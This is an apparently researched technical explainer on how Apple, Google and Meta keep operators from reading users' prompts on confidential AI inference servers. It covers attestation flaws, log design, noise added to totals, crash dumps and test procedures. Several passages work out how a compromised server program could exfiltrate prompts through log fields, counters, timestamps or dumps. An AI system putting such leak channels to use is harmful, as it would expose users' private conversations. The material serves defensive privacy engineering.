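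Other settings in AMD's policy section affect what a host can learn. One hides even the encrypted contents of memory, whose repeated patterns can reveal information. Another turns off power readings, which the host could also use to infer information. Hess and colleagues recommended that WhatsApp require both settings and ban a type of add-on memory that might help someone tamper with a running machine. Meta replied that its kernel did not yet support these settings and that it was working with its vendors. The reviewers treated the recommendation as a way to strengthen the system and still considered the issue only partly resolved in August 2025.

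Apple will need a similar distinction on Google Cloud, where it plans to give outside researchers access to live servers in a "research mode". This should make Apple's claims easier to test, provided that ordinary users' phones can recognize those servers and avoid sending them anything.

### Settings that behave like code

Engineers change settings far more often than programs, and usually with less review. But a setting can determine which program starts, which files it loads and where it sends its logs. Reviewers of Meta's pre-launch system found two places where the host could take control of the virtual machine by supplying settings that didn't change its attestation.

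The first involved environment variables, which are named values, such as another server's address, that a program reads when it starts. Meta's virtual machine took some of these values from a disk that the host supplied and the measurement did not cover. On Linux, certain environment variables can make a program load extra code. Hess and colleagues explain that a Meta engineer with access to the host could have used one to run code of their choice inside the virtual machine, with full privileges. WhatsApp would have received a valid attestation and sent users' messages as usual.

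In this scenario, the engineer needs only SSH access to the host, not a login to the confidential virtual machine, because the virtual machine trusts a file from the host that can bring in new code. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of environment variable names and limits their values to 50 characters, using only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. The reviewers advised Meta to stop passing outside data through environment variables in the longer term.

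The second flaw involved ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it is running on. These tables can include small programs that the operating system runs to set up a device, and those programs can access memory. In a virtual machine, the tables come from the host, so a malicious host could have described a fake device and used its setup program to reach protected memory. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, an attacker could have extracted messages or encryption keys this way while the attestation still appeared valid.

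Meta replaced the software that starts the virtual machine with a version based on Google's open-source Project Oak. The new software compares the hardware tables supplied by the host with an expected digest, which is part of AMD's launch measurement. Different tables will fail the check, and changing the expected digest will produce a measurement that is not in the public log.

Trail of Bits concludes from the audit that a protected machine must either measure a piece of data or treat it as hostile. Each of the two repairs takes one of these approaches. The hardware tables are now measured, so outsiders can tell when they change. The environment variables still come from the host without measurement, and users depend on the code that checks them. Because that code is part of the published image, researchers can at least look for mistakes in it.

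In 2026 Drinor, a researcher at Sentry Security, found a comparable problem in Apple's system, even though the trust cache was working. The flaw was in darwin-init, which runs first on Apple's servers and installs the cryptexes. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes how a specially made archive could place files outside their intended folder. Drinor used this to add a configuration file for a logging service that Apple had already approved. The service then sent its records to a server Drinor controlled.

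Those records included the names of the apps making requests, request identifiers, response times and token counts, which indicate how long a prompt is. Cyber Security News does not mention any prompt text in them. The attestation looked the same because it covered the approved software but not the files on the writable volume. The volume's random encryption key did not help either, because the server restarts its programs without a full reboot to finish its setup, and the new file survived that restart.

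Drinor tested the flaw only in the simulated server that Apple provides for research, so the same steps might not have worked in Apple's data centers. An attacker would also have needed what MITRE's *CVE 2026 20685* (2026), the official vulnerability record, calls a "privileged network position", which an insider is more likely to have than an ordinary user. Apple paid a $150,000 bounty and tightened the handling of file paths in release 5E290.3. The record lists no change to what the attestation covers, so another flaw that let someone write to the same volume might cause a similar problem.

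Apple also allows some settings to change while a server is running. ConductAtlas's list of topics from Apple's revised security guide includes "runtime-configurable properties" and files that a server can download between restarts. An appendix covers the services that read these settings. The list does not include the individual settings or their permitted values.

The trust cache limits what settings can do. A setting can choose only among behaviors that an approved program already contains, so it can't add a shell to a server that has none. Researchers can examine the published programs for dangerous options. This limit is useful but fairly loose. The logging service, for example, was an approved program that could send records to a chosen address. A safer design would restrict each setting to harmless values. Operators might be able to set the number of simultaneous requests between one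 and 64, for example, while the destination for logs stayed fixed in the measured image.

### Separate rules for repair and serving

Google has separate access rules for repair and for serving because someone repairing a broken machine may need tools that a serving image excludes. The rules govern which commands, files and services administrators can use, and the strict serving rules override any others on the machine.

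Switching rules alone would not be enough, because a technician with broad permissions could leave behind an extra program or an altered file that would still be there when users' data arrived. Google requires a fresh installation between the two states, which should remove such leftovers. Google also told Anderson and colleagues that each machine checks its critical files when it starts, so that changes made under the broad rules cannot weaken the strict ones.

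Google's strict rules seem to restrict administration commands rather than remove them from its infrastructure. If so, a mistake in the rules could restore access on a running server, whereas on Apple's servers someone would also have to find a way to load the missing program. But Google's approach lets its staff repair these machines with systems they already use elsewhere.

Anderson and colleagues reviewed the rules only as written and had limited knowledge of Google's internal systems. They wrote that confirming the rules were complete and correctly applied would take significant additional effort. They also advised Google to test the running system and check that its technical controls do what the design requires.

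## Replacing free-form logs with fixed, reviewed output

An engineer who cannot log in to an inference server depends on what the server sends out. Most of that is logs, which record individual events, and metrics, which are running measurements such as the number of waiting requests. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, operators need signals about health, capacity, failures and attestation, but they don't need prompts, replies, model weights or keys. A single line of an ordinary log often contains both kinds of information.

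### A log line with a prompt in it

Suppose a user pastes a long medical report into a chatbot and the server rejects it. A developer who wanted to investigate such failures might have written code that produces this line:

```
2026-12-01 14:03:22.418917 ERROR user 48213: prompt too long (18342 tokens, 41 ms): "My biopsy came back positive and I haven't told my family. Here is the full report..."
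```

The developer wrote the words "prompt too long" in advance, and the program filled in the rest of the log line as it ran. Developers log the rejected input because it helps them reproduce the fault, but the line then goes to a log store, where other employees may be able to search it for months. Apple warns that a new version of an AI service could start routinely logging user data without outside researchers being able to detect it.

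Prompts can also get into logs by accident. If a Python program tries to convert the word "biopsy" from a user's prompt to a number, the error message quotes the word. A program that logs its errors will then log that piece of the prompt.

A structured log prevents this by fixing the fields and their permitted values before release. The same failure might produce this record:

```
error=PROMPT_TOO_LONG  prompt_tokens=16384-32767  duration_ms=32-63
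```

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| error | Eight codes: none, prompt too long, bad format, timeout, out of memory, model not loaded, canceled, other |
| prompt_tokens | Sixteen ranges, each starting at twice the previous one, with the last starting at 32,768 tokens |
| duration_ms | Sixteen ranges, from about a millisecond to more than 32 seconds |

An engineer can still count the rejected prompts. If their lengths all fall in one range, someone may have set the length limit too low. The log no longer includes the prompt, the user's number or the exact time, although the log store can add the time rounded to the nearest minute.

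Programmers often use "structured log" more loosely, for any record with named fields. The protection comes from the list of permitted values, so a record with a "message" field that accepts any text would meet that looser definition but leak as much as the original line.

### An information budget

A provider can calculate the most information such a record could reveal. A field with eight possible values carries at most three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one value out of eight. Each of the two fields with 16 ranges carries at most four bits. The record therefore carries at most 11 bits and can take only 2,048 forms. By comparison, a 4-kilobyte prompt, roughly 700 words of English, occupies 32,768 bits.

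This limit holds even if an intruder rewrites the serving program to leak prompts through the record. A reviewer of a free-text field has to anticipate everything that might end up in it.

The limit applies to a single record, however. A malicious program that kept a prompt in memory could send 11 bits of it with each later request and finish after 2,979 records, which would take about five minutes on a server handling ten requests a second. Compressing the text to around two bits per character would cut that to 75 seconds. A provider therefore also has to limit how many records leave the server and how long a program can hold on to data. Apple's servers periodically recycle the areas of memory that handle user data in case any remains there unexpectedly, and this could also interrupt a slow leak.

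Exact times add a lot to the budget. A timestamp in microseconds has 60 million possible values within a minute, or nearly 26 bits, more than twice as many as the rest of the record. A malicious program could encode data in those bits by delaying each record slightly.

Even an accurate timestamp can help someone match a request to a person. Anderson and colleagues describe how Google could compare when a phone proves its right to use Private AI Compute with when a request reaches the inference server. The match is weak when many people's requests overlap, but it could identify the sender if only one person is using the service. The reviewers rated this a medium risk that would be hard to exploit, and Google replied that its heavy traffic already makes such matching difficult.

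Logged sizes cause similar problems. Someone who regularly uploads very large documents stands out, and a person with a copy of a document could count its tokens and search the logs for that exact number, such as 18,342. If the logs recorded only the range 16,384–32,767, the search would match many other documents. Encryption alone does not hide sizes. Google did not pad the messages that Anderson and colleagues examined, so an observer could infer the length of the original text from the length of the encrypted text. Anderson and colleagues considered this generally harmless by itself but recommended padding for especially sensitive applications.

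Even a small output budget can leave room for a damaging fact. An error code meaning "blocked: self-harm" takes up no more room than one meaning "timeout", but anyone who can connect it to a person learns something very private. A cautious designer would give all blocked requests the same code, or release only totals for them.

### Leaving out the general-purpose log

On an ordinary server, any program can write any text to the system log, so a developer can leak user data with one line of code. Apple's AI servers have no general-purpose logging mechanism. Only structured logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave the machine. Apple says several independent layers of review help catch user data that might otherwise leak.

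A background program called splunkloggingd filters the logs before they leave the server. Apple has published the program's source code so researchers can study the filter. It also offers up to $50,000 for reports of user data exposed by a deployment or configuration mistake.

The source code does not prove what the filter does in production. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports a discrepancy between published code and production behavior in another part of the system. Each request includes a credential showing that the device may use the service, and Apple's published server code checks the credential's signature. The researchers sent a request with the signature replaced by zeros and the other necessary fields intact, and Apple's servers processed it. The researchers concluded that the check exists but does not seem to be active.

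A log filter could be inactive in the same way as the missing check, although the experiment did not involve the filter and the missing check did not expose anyone's prompt. To rule out an inactive filter, a researcher would need to examine the compiled program, which Apple publishes and which the server's attestation covers. Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple's compiled programs lack the labels that would help readers follow them, and that outsiders cannot rebuild them from source to check for differences. Apple's simulated server makes the task easier because researchers can send it test prompts and inspect the output.

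Logs may also go to the wrong place even when a filter works correctly, as they did when Drinor redirected an approved logging service in the simulated server. Accounts of that test mention no prompt text, but an ordinary log redirected the same way could have exposed far more.

### Removing everything the programmer did not write

Google lets its engineers write ordinary log messages in Private AI Compute and automatically removes the risky parts. Google explained the mechanism to Anderson and colleagues after they had delivered their report. All processing that handles user data carries a tag, which is passed along when one server sends work to another through a remote procedure call. If a program inside the trust boundary writes a log message while handling tagged work, the logging software removes every string that is not a literal in the source code.

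A literal is text that a programmer typed into the source code. In the biopsy example, Google's rule would keep "prompt too long" and remove the quoted prompt. Many redaction tools search for text that looks like a name, card number or password, and they miss anything that doesn't match their patterns. Google's rule avoids that problem because programmers write the source code before users write their prompts, so the code can't contain them.

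Google's explanation covers strings but not numbers. The serving program represents each token by a number, so anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn a list of those numbers back into text. Google may remove these numbers too, but a second rule would be needed for them if the first applied only to strings.

Redaction can also remove the information an engineer needs. Apple's *Recording Private Data in the System Log*, a guide for Mac developers, shows a log entry in which a placeholder has replaced the result of a security check. The developer can recover the result by turning on private logging and repeating the test. On an inference server, a setting like that would be a residual channel.

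Google acknowledges that its redaction could fail in three ways. A programmer could write code that deliberately avoids it, someone could disable it through a configuration change, or the redaction software could have a bug. Google relies on code review to catch the first two, release controls as a further check on configuration changes, and automated tests to catch bugs.

A separate set of policies determines whether a message may leave the protected machines. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* describes rules for monitoring, logs and memory dumps that are set for each piece of data according to its sensitivity. The default is "no egress", so nothing leaves unless a rule permits it. If a developer adds a field and forgets to write a rule for it, the field stays inside, whereas it would leak if egress were allowed by default.

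Anderson and colleagues reviewed the lists that restrict Private AI Compute's calls to other Google services. They looked briefly at more than 370 connections and found few obvious privacy concerns. Google's team acknowledged that the lists cannot stop a malicious program, which could ignore them.

Google has a stricter design in developer preview, called Encrypted Zone, that does not require trusting the program that produces the metrics. Google's *System overview* describes it as a way to run closed-source software, such as a company's own inference server, on confidential hardware. An open-source program called the enforcer controls everything that enters or leaves. Outside auditors can examine the enforcer and its settings without seeing the closed-source program.

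According to Google's *Observability*, the settings list each permitted metric and the limited set of labels it may carry. The enforcer discards everything else, and the inference server cannot create new metrics while it runs. Otherwise, a compromised server could create a metric for every request and put the prompt's text in the metric's name. The documented rules restrict names and labels but not metric values, so a compromised server could presumably still leak data slowly through approved metrics.

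The preview also has a much larger gap, because anything the inference server prints as ordinary text bypasses the enforcer. For the production version, Google plans either to disable this output or to require a visible break-glass event before anyone can read it.

### Text, records and counters at Meta

Meta treats text logs, structured logs and numerical counters differently, but all three leave the confidential virtual machine through controlled channels. Operating-system logs may not leave. Any filter must be part of the attested image, so staff cannot loosen it on a running server. They have to change the code and have the change reviewed.

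Text logs come from programs that print messages in no fixed format. A logging service inside the virtual machine writes each message, unfiltered, to a file that stays there. It also passes a copy to an exporter, which sends the message to Meta only if it matches an approved pattern. A central team maintains the patterns for shared services. Application owners study their own logs and list the messages that help with troubleshooting and contain no user data.

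Nobody outside the virtual machine can open the unfiltered file, but an intruder who broke in might find text from earlier requests there if the application had logged any. Apple avoids this risk by having no general-purpose log.

Each application's owners define the fields in its structured logs. Meta's example has a request identifier, the operation, the class of error and a redacted stack trace. A stack trace lists the functions that were running when an error occurred, and often comes with an error message that may quote the user's input. Meta describes redacting these traces as the filter's main purpose. Its structured logs are less strict than the three-field record above because they still contain some text produced while the program runs.

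This filter runs inside the application, unlike the filter for text logs. An intruder who controlled the application could apparently skip the redaction and send arbitrary text to Meta's log store, so Meta's filter is better suited to catching honest mistakes. Encrypted Zone's separate enforcer addresses the threat of such an intruder for metrics.

A standard 128-bit request identifier could also leak data, because it has room for 16 characters of a prompt, more than ten times the capacity of the other fields in the earlier example. A program not designed to leak data would choose the identifier at random, so it would contain nothing about the user. It would still let someone connect several records of the same request.

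Service counters are numbers that an application's owners define, such as requests served or failed. Meta exports them from the virtual machine without filtering, on the grounds that they are purely numerical and contain no user data. This reasoning works well against accidental leaks but less well against sabotage. If each counter is a 64-bit number, 512 readings can encode a full 4-kilobyte prompt. Protection against a malicious counter depends on the owners, who review every exported counter, and on outsiders who inspect the published image.

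Operating-system counters measure the load on the machine. Meta exports processor and memory use for the virtual machine as a whole but not for individual programs. It also exports disk use and a few measurements from the graphics processor, including utilization, temperature and power draw.

Frequent readings could become a side channel. A model generates its reply one token at a time, so readings of the graphics processor's activity, if taken often enough, might show when a reply began and roughly how long it was. An average over a minute would usually blend many requests together. Meta limits its readings to a time resolution it considers safe but doesn't give a figure. Engineers who need more detail can use a separate, rate-limited diagnostic channel.

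Graphics processors also report their condition through a hardware connection that bypasses the virtual machine. Meta has started with basic facts such as the firmware version and expects to add more. In confidential mode, this connection provides only data that Meta considers non-sensitive.

### Adding noise to totals

Totals reveal less than individual records, but a small total can still expose someone. If a dashboard shows no blocked requests before a person uses a feature and one afterward, anyone who knows when the person used it can guess that their request was blocked.

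Differential privacy limits what a published total can reveal about one person. If two datasets are identical except that one includes that person, the probability of publishing any given result from one can be at most e^ε times the probability of publishing it from the other. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1 the probabilities can differ by a factor of about 2.7, and at ε = 0.1 by a factor of about 1.1.

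If each person can add at most one to a count, the server can meet this standard by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The probability density of a noise value x is (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), which falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. Adding or removing one person moves the true count by at most one, so it changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε.

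| ε | Scale of the noise | Range for a true count of 10,000, 95% of the time | Range for a true count of 2, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9,997 to 10,003 | −1 to 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9,970 to 10,030 | −28 to 32 |

With ε = 0.1, the noise rarely changes a count of 10,000 errors by more than 0.3 percent. But it makes two errors hard to distinguish from none, which hinders an engineer diagnosing a rare fault as well as an observer.

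The server has to add the noise before the count leaves the trust boundary, or operators could read the true figure. It also has to limit how much one person can add to the count. If one person could account for 500 errors instead of one, the noise would need to be 500 times as large to give the same protection.

That second requirement conflicts with anonymous requests. If a server cannot link requests from the same phone, it cannot cap that phone's contribution, so its privacy guarantee may cover a single request rather than a person. Repeated reports weaken the protection further. If one person can affect every hourly total in a day, 24 totals, each with ε = 1, have a combined ε of up to 24.

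Google uses confidential federated analytics to produce totals of this kind. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* names it as an example of the technology used in deployments that need analytics, so that Google sees only anonymous statistics. Open-source software processes the individual data inside confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider system. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google uses that system to study generative AI features that run on people's devices.

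These analytics can reveal problems that don't show up in server logs that omit prompts. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) gives the examples of a translation model that handles new regional slang poorly and suggested replies so socially awkward that users ignore them. It lists Pixel Recorder and the Gboard keyboard among the products that use federated analytics.

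They are less suited to raising an alarm during an outage. 2026 conference slides published by USENIX, a computing association, describe Google production jobs that process up to about 100,000 inputs per batch with a small Gemma model. The jobs run on ordinary processors inside protected machines, where speed and memory make models above 20 billion parameters difficult to use. The slides give a per-user ε of 1 for one task, label discovery.

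Encrypted Zone does not yet have differential privacy, but Google's *Future directions* proposes adding noise to metrics before they leave the protected machine. Developers could then collect more varied totals than Encrypted Zone's strict list of approved metrics now allows.

### Approving a new field

Suppose engineers want to know why some long prompts are slow. Serving programs can save work by reusing calculations from earlier prompts that began with the same text, so the engineers ask for a field showing how much of each prompt the server handled this way.

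An exact percentage would be risky because it could reveal that someone else had recently sent the same text. Four ranges might be enough: none, less than half, at least half, and all. The field would then add two bits, raising the earlier record's limit from 11 bits to 13.

Meta's rules and Apple's layers of review suggest a procedure like this:

1. The engineer explains what decision the field will inform and why the existing fields are not enough.
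2. The engineer lists every permitted value and adds the field's bits to the record's total.
3. The engineer traces the value back to its source. A value derived from the prompt needs more scrutiny than one derived from the machine's temperature.
4. Reviewers outside the team examine both the code that produces the value and the rule that lets it leave.
5. Testers send prompts containing a unique marker phrase. They include malformed requests, timeouts and deliberate failures, then search all the server's output for the phrase, including encoded versions of it.
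6. The provider builds the field and its rule into the next image, so that the attestation covers both.
7. The owners check the field regularly and remove it when they no longer need it.

Adding a field this way is much slower than logging in and turning on an extra message. Meta builds its filters into the virtual machine image and releases new base images about once a week, so engineers who discover a missing field during an outage may have to manage without it. They need to think about likely failures well in advance.

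### How filters fail

An approved pattern can easily be too broad. A pattern that accepts only "Request failed: timeout" is safe, but one that accepts any text after "Request failed" could let the biopsy prompt through. A loosely written pattern can also become unsafe later, if a new version of the serving program adds the user's input to a message that the pattern still matches.

Google's tag protects a message only if the tag reaches the program that writes the message. For example, a program that queues requests to process later has to keep the tag with each one. Google says its software preserves the tag through every layer. Its documentation lists three programs that process raw user data, but Anderson and colleagues could not feasibly confirm that user data reaches no others. They also found that Google's developers could read a program's error output after a crash, so any text the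 redaction missed could also leak there.

They advised Google to have outside auditors evaluate its logging rules and make sure sensitive data never enters application logs. This is sensible advice for any provider, because the engineers who write a log message often help write the rule that approves it, and they are likely to overlook the same unusual input both times.

Outsiders can already do some of this work on Apple's and Meta's systems, because both companies give researchers software images that contain their filters. In November 2025, Google promised more access to its programs but had published only their digests, which do not show what a filter lets through.

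## Handling crash reports and remote diagnostics

A crash can produce output that no programmer planned, unlike the messages a log filter handles. When a program fails, the operating system can save a copy of its memory, called a crash dump or core dump. An engineer can later open the dump in a debugger and see the program's data at the moment of failure. For a fault that occurs once a month, a dump may be the only good evidence. But it also shows nearly everything a live debugger would have, so a provider that bans debuggers but keeps ordinary crash dumps has removed little access.

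### What a dump of a model server contains

A model server's memory contains the prompts and replies in progress, both as text and as token IDs. A busy server handles many requests at once, so one crash report can include dozens of people's conversations. The memory also contains encryption keys for open connections and may contain the model's weights.

The largest item derived from users' words is the attention cache. To choose each new token, a model refers back to all the earlier ones, and processing them again every time would be slow. The server therefore stores two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. (These keys have nothing to do with encryption.) Every layer of the model has several "key-value heads", and each head stores its own pair of lists. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, where each list has 128 numbers and each number occupies 2 bytes.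 One token then needs:

2 lists × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

The cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 3.3 GB. The text takes up roughly 40 kilobytes, so the cache is about 80,000 times larger.

Someone who has the model's weights can often turn the key-value cache back into text, even though the cache looks like noise. In the first layer of a typical model, a token's value vector depends only on which token it is, so each stored vector can be matched to a token in the vocabulary. A tool that deleted all the readable text from a crash dump but left the cache would leave the conversation recoverable.

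An ordinary core dump copies only main memory. Conversation caches and the working copy of the weights normally sit in the graphics processor's own memory, and engineers need a separate tool to dump that. But servers often load weights through main memory, and some move idle conversations' caches there to free up graphics memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per weight. Writing that to disk at 2 GB per second would take 70 seconds, so an operator might turn off full dumps for speed alone.

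Providers can reduce the sensitive data in a crash dump. Meta turns off the persistent attention cache in its model server, so each request's cache lasts only as long as the request. A dump might still contain traces of finished conversations, because programs often release memory without overwriting it. Apple's own servers keep the keys that decrypt requests in the Secure Enclave, and nobody can extract them, so a dump of the serving program should not contain them.

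Even a small crash report can reveal sensitive data. *Crashing Privacy* (2018), a study of one browser's leaked crash reports, warns that the memory excerpt in a report may include usernames, passwords and encryption keys. Browsers typically ask for permission before sending a report, but when an inference server crashes, the people whose prompts are in memory don't get that choice and may not know about the crash.

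### Four ways to handle a crash

| Choice | What the engineer gets | What it usually explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dump | An exit code, the software version and the usual metrics | Running out of memory, a bad release, one faulty machine | Which part of the program failed |
| Stack trace without memory contents | The names of the functions that were running | Repeated crashes in one function, or a program stuck waiting for itself | Why a value was wrong |
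| Scrubbed dump that only two people together can open | Much of the program's internal state | Corrupted queues, counters that disagree, slow memory leaks | Faults that depend on the words of a prompt |
| Analysis inside the trust boundary | Answers to questions written in advance | Known kinds of fault, including some that depend on the prompt | Faults that nobody anticipated |

An engineer without a crash dump has to rely on patterns in when and where the crashes happen. If they began with a new release, the engineer can roll it back without knowing the cause, and if they all happen on one machine, someone can replace it. A rare crash spread across the whole fleet is much harder to diagnose, and the engineer may have to reproduce it on a test machine.

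A stack trace helps a great deal with ordinary programming mistakes. If every crash ends in the function that adds tokens to the attention cache, an engineer can start by reading that function. But even a small crash report can contain more than a stack trace. *ΔBreakpad* (2017), a paper on a widely used crash-reporting library, explains that a "minidump" is much smaller than a core dump but still includes complete stacks. The stack is the area of memory where functions keep their temporary data, which on a model server could include part of a prompt. Minidumps include the stacks because released programs usually lack the information needed to interpret them on the spot, so a collection server does that later. To export only function names, a provider has to interpret the stacks inside the protected machine.

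Even then, the trace can contain user data if the program has damaged its memory. Suppose a bug lets a prompt spill past the end of its storage area and onto the stack. Where the crash reporter would normally read the 8-byte address of a function, it reads eight characters of the prompt instead. "My biops" would appear in the report as the address 0x73706f696220794d, which anyone could convert back to text. Meta leaves out any entry in a trace that it cannot match to a known function. This prevents the leak, but it also removes evidence that an engineer investigating memory damage would want.

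Scrubbing a full dump is harder, because the tool has to find all the user data. *Knowledge & Learning-based Adaptable System for Sensitive Information Identification and Handling* (2021) describes keeping sensitive data in a marked section of memory and removing that section from every dump. This fails if the program copies data out of the section, which model servers do constantly as they split prompts into tokens, combine requests into batches and insert text into error messages. Requiring two people to open the dump stops a curious engineer from browsing it alone, but both people will see whatever the scrubber missed.

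A program on the protected machine could inspect the failed process and report only "cache allocation failed, 33 to 64 active requests", so that no one is given the memory itself. This analyzer should run separately from the program that crashed. The Breakpad library partly works this way. It only saves the crash information and leaves a separate process to send it, which makes the original fault less likely to corrupt the report. However, the analyzer will also fail if the whole virtual machine does.

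### The crash test at Google

Google disabled core dumps in the production programs of Private AI Compute, and Anderson and colleagues at NCC Group checked this in 2025. They reviewed the configuration files for three programs: the front end that receives requests from phones, the pipeline that assigns requests to machines, and the model server. They were not allowed to use Google's internal systems directly, so Google shared a screen showing its deployment tools and crashed each running program. None of the crashes produced a core dump.

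But the tool that Google's engineers use to investigate crashes still displayed standard error, the output stream where programs normally write error messages, so developers could have seen any user data in it. Anderson and colleagues advised Google to prove that protected data never reaches standard error. They noted that the error output on the crash status page did not seem to expose sensitive data, possibly because of redaction, and rated the finding "informational", their lowest risk level.

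Google replied after receiving the report that it believed its log redaction already did what the reviewers recommended.

In its reply, Google describes redacting log messages, but some crash output bypasses logging software. When a program crashes, the language runtime or a third-party library may write directly to standard error. Google may filter this output too, but did not mention it in the reply.

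Anderson and colleagues also found two settings in the model server's configuration that enabled a remote core dump option, although ordinary core dumps were off. Google said the feature collected metadata about a crash without exposing memory contents to its team. The reviewers do not list the metadata or report testing what the feature sends. If it can also send memory, users' privacy depends on how Google configures it. The reviewers also say it was unclear whether some programs rely on configuration packages that Google's transparency log does not track. They recommend tracking these packages, which would matter if a dump setting changed.

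The test covered only three programs because, according to Google's documentation, no others process raw user data. Anderson and colleagues could not feasibly confirm this. They also describe another group of servers, the AI Safety Modules, which check the model's replies for policy violations and copyrighted text. A reply that summarizes someone's email contains much of the email. Google may not count replies as raw user data, but a crash in one of these servers could still expose them, and the report does not describe crashing one.

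The reviewers also had to trust the tools on Google's screen to show every dump, and Google's assurance that standard error never contains private data. The demonstration is decent evidence that the normal dump mechanism was off in those three programs on that day, but much weaker evidence about other paths by which data could leak.

In the overview of the same report, Anderson and colleagues write that crash dumps, "if any", have user data removed "as much as possible", and that access to them has further protections such as dual control, which requires two people to act together. But in the test section, they write that Google disabled core dumps in production. They do not explain the difference. Both statements could be true if Google keeps scrubbed dumps for other programs, or if the overview describes a fallback. The timing may also explain the difference, since the architecture review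 took place in April and May and the detailed reviews ran from June to September.

Users' conversations are better protected if no crash dump is created. A dump scrubbed "as much as possible" may still contain part of a conversation, which two employees could read together.

### Meta's diagnostic service

Meta analyzes faults inside the trust boundary. A service called TEE Secure Analysis (TSA) runs inside each confidential virtual machine and answers requests from operators outside. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area such as one of these machines.) Meta does not allow operating-system logs to leave the machine, so its engineers rely on TSA for low-level information about faults.

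When an operator sends a request, a program called the Task Manager checks whether that person is on an access list. The request then enters the virtual machine over the VSOCK channel. Inside, TSA offers what Meta calls a deterministic interface to a small set of operational data. This should mean that operators can choose from built-in commands but not write new ones. Some commands have a rate limit.

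The Task Manager runs outside the virtual machine, so someone who took control of the host might get around the access list. Each command therefore has to be safe no matter who sends it. The rate limits are part of TSA, where the host cannot change them.

Two kinds of information can leave through TSA: crash reports without the unrecognized stack entries, and system measurements in more detail than Meta exports routinely. The rate limits matter most for these measurements, because frequent readings can become a side channel. The limits also slow down anyone trying to smuggle data out through command output. If a command returned 1,000 bytes, an operator could collect 86 MB a day by running it every second, but only 1.4 MB if limited to once a minute. Meta does not give its actual limits.

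Meta's paper describes types of data but does not list the service's commands. The service is part of the published machine image, so researchers with access to that image can find the commands in the program. Meta also could not add a command that returned a process's memory without logging a new image. This is an advantage over Google's crash tool, which outsiders saw only on a shared screen.

TSA refreshes files such as the list of withdrawn software versions through the same channel that stays open. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours. Phones check the list before trusting a server, so a server that stopped receiving updates would soon become unusable.

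An open channel lets an attacker on the host send malformed requests or files at any time. A bug in the code that checks them could let the attacker in, so TSA is one of the more important programs for outside researchers to examine.

With these tools, a Meta engineer could learn that the model server crashed while allocating memory, and perhaps that memory use had been rising for an hour. The engineer could not open the attention cache to see which conversation filled it. If the fault happened only with a certain kind of prompt, the engineer might be able to infer the kind from the function names, but would not see an example.

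### What Apple discloses about crash reports

Apple's requirements for Private Cloud Compute forbid keeping user data after the server returns its reply, even for debugging. An ordinary crash dump containing prompts would break that rule, even if only two senior engineers could open it. If a server wrote a dump to its data volume, the file would become unreadable at the next full reboot.

The rule still allows a crash report that contains no user data. Apple's security guide has a chapter on management and operations. The one-line summary in ConductAtlas's copy of the guide's contents states that the servers support "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities", so Apple evidently has some way to investigate faults. The summary does not establish whether the servers export stack traces or, if they do, how Apple removes user data from them.

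The same question applies to Apple's machines in Google's data centers, where either the host software or the virtual machine could crash. A dump of the host alone should contain the virtual machine's memory only in encrypted form. In June 2026 Apple promised more detail about these machines in a later update to the guide.

### A test with planted text

Testers can check crash handling with the same marker phrases they use to check a new log field. They put the phrases in prompts, force a crash, and search for them everywhere outside the trust boundary. Anderson and colleagues' report describes induced crashes at Google but does not mention marker phrases, which would have given direct evidence of whether prompts reach the error stream.

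A thorough test might run as follows:

1. Create a long random marker for each place that user data can appear, such as the prompt, an attached file and the file's name. For the reply, instruct the model to write a marker backward, so that the reversed version appears only in its output. A match will then show where the data came from.
2. Turn on ordinary dumps and turn off redaction in an isolated test system, then crash the server. The search should find the markers. If it doesn't, the search is faulty, and a clean result later would mean nothing.
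3. Restore the exact production image and settings, including any remote-dump options.
4. Force several kinds of failure: an error message that quotes its input, an invalid memory access, memory exhaustion, a frozen program that a supervisor has to kill, and a crash of the whole virtual machine. Use a special test build to make a prompt spill onto the stack.
5. Repeat each failure while the server is reading the prompt, while it is writing the reply, and shortly after it has finished. The last case tests whether the server really deletes the data.
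6. Search the crash tool, error output, dump storage, log store, diagnostic replies and the host's disks. Search again a day or two later, because some crash reporters wait for a restart before sending anything.

Testers should search for the marker's original text, its token numbers, common encodings, and fragments as short as eight characters, including fragments in reversed byte order, which would look like addresses. A text search will miss any part of the attention cache in a dump, so testers also need to check the size and type of every file that leaves the machine and treat an unexplained gigabyte of data as a failure.

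Most of this requires the provider's cooperation. Dittmar and colleagues built a tool that sends custom prompts to Apple's live service, so an outsider could plant a marker there, but only Apple could search its internal systems for it. Outsiders can do more in Apple's simulated server, where they can crash the published software and watch what it tries to send. But Apple modifies that software slightly to run on a Mac, and a simulated crash cannot show how Apple has configured its data centers. The live research servers that Apple has promised on Google Cloud could help with the configuration problem.

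The provider should repeat the test for each release, since a new library may bring its own crash handler. If 300 independent test crashes of one kind leak no marker, testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such crashes would leak one. A fleet with 1,000 such crashes a day could still have almost ten leaks daily, so a provider that wants a stronger guarantee needs many more trials or a design that leaves less data to leak.

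## Controlling software updates, firmware and management hardware

A new software release could restore a shell, re-enable crash dumps or remove a log filter. The people who write, approve and sign software therefore hold a kind of privileged access, even if none of them can log in. Meta's weekly base images give a dishonest engineer roughly 50 opportunities a year to make such a change.

### From code review to the user's phone

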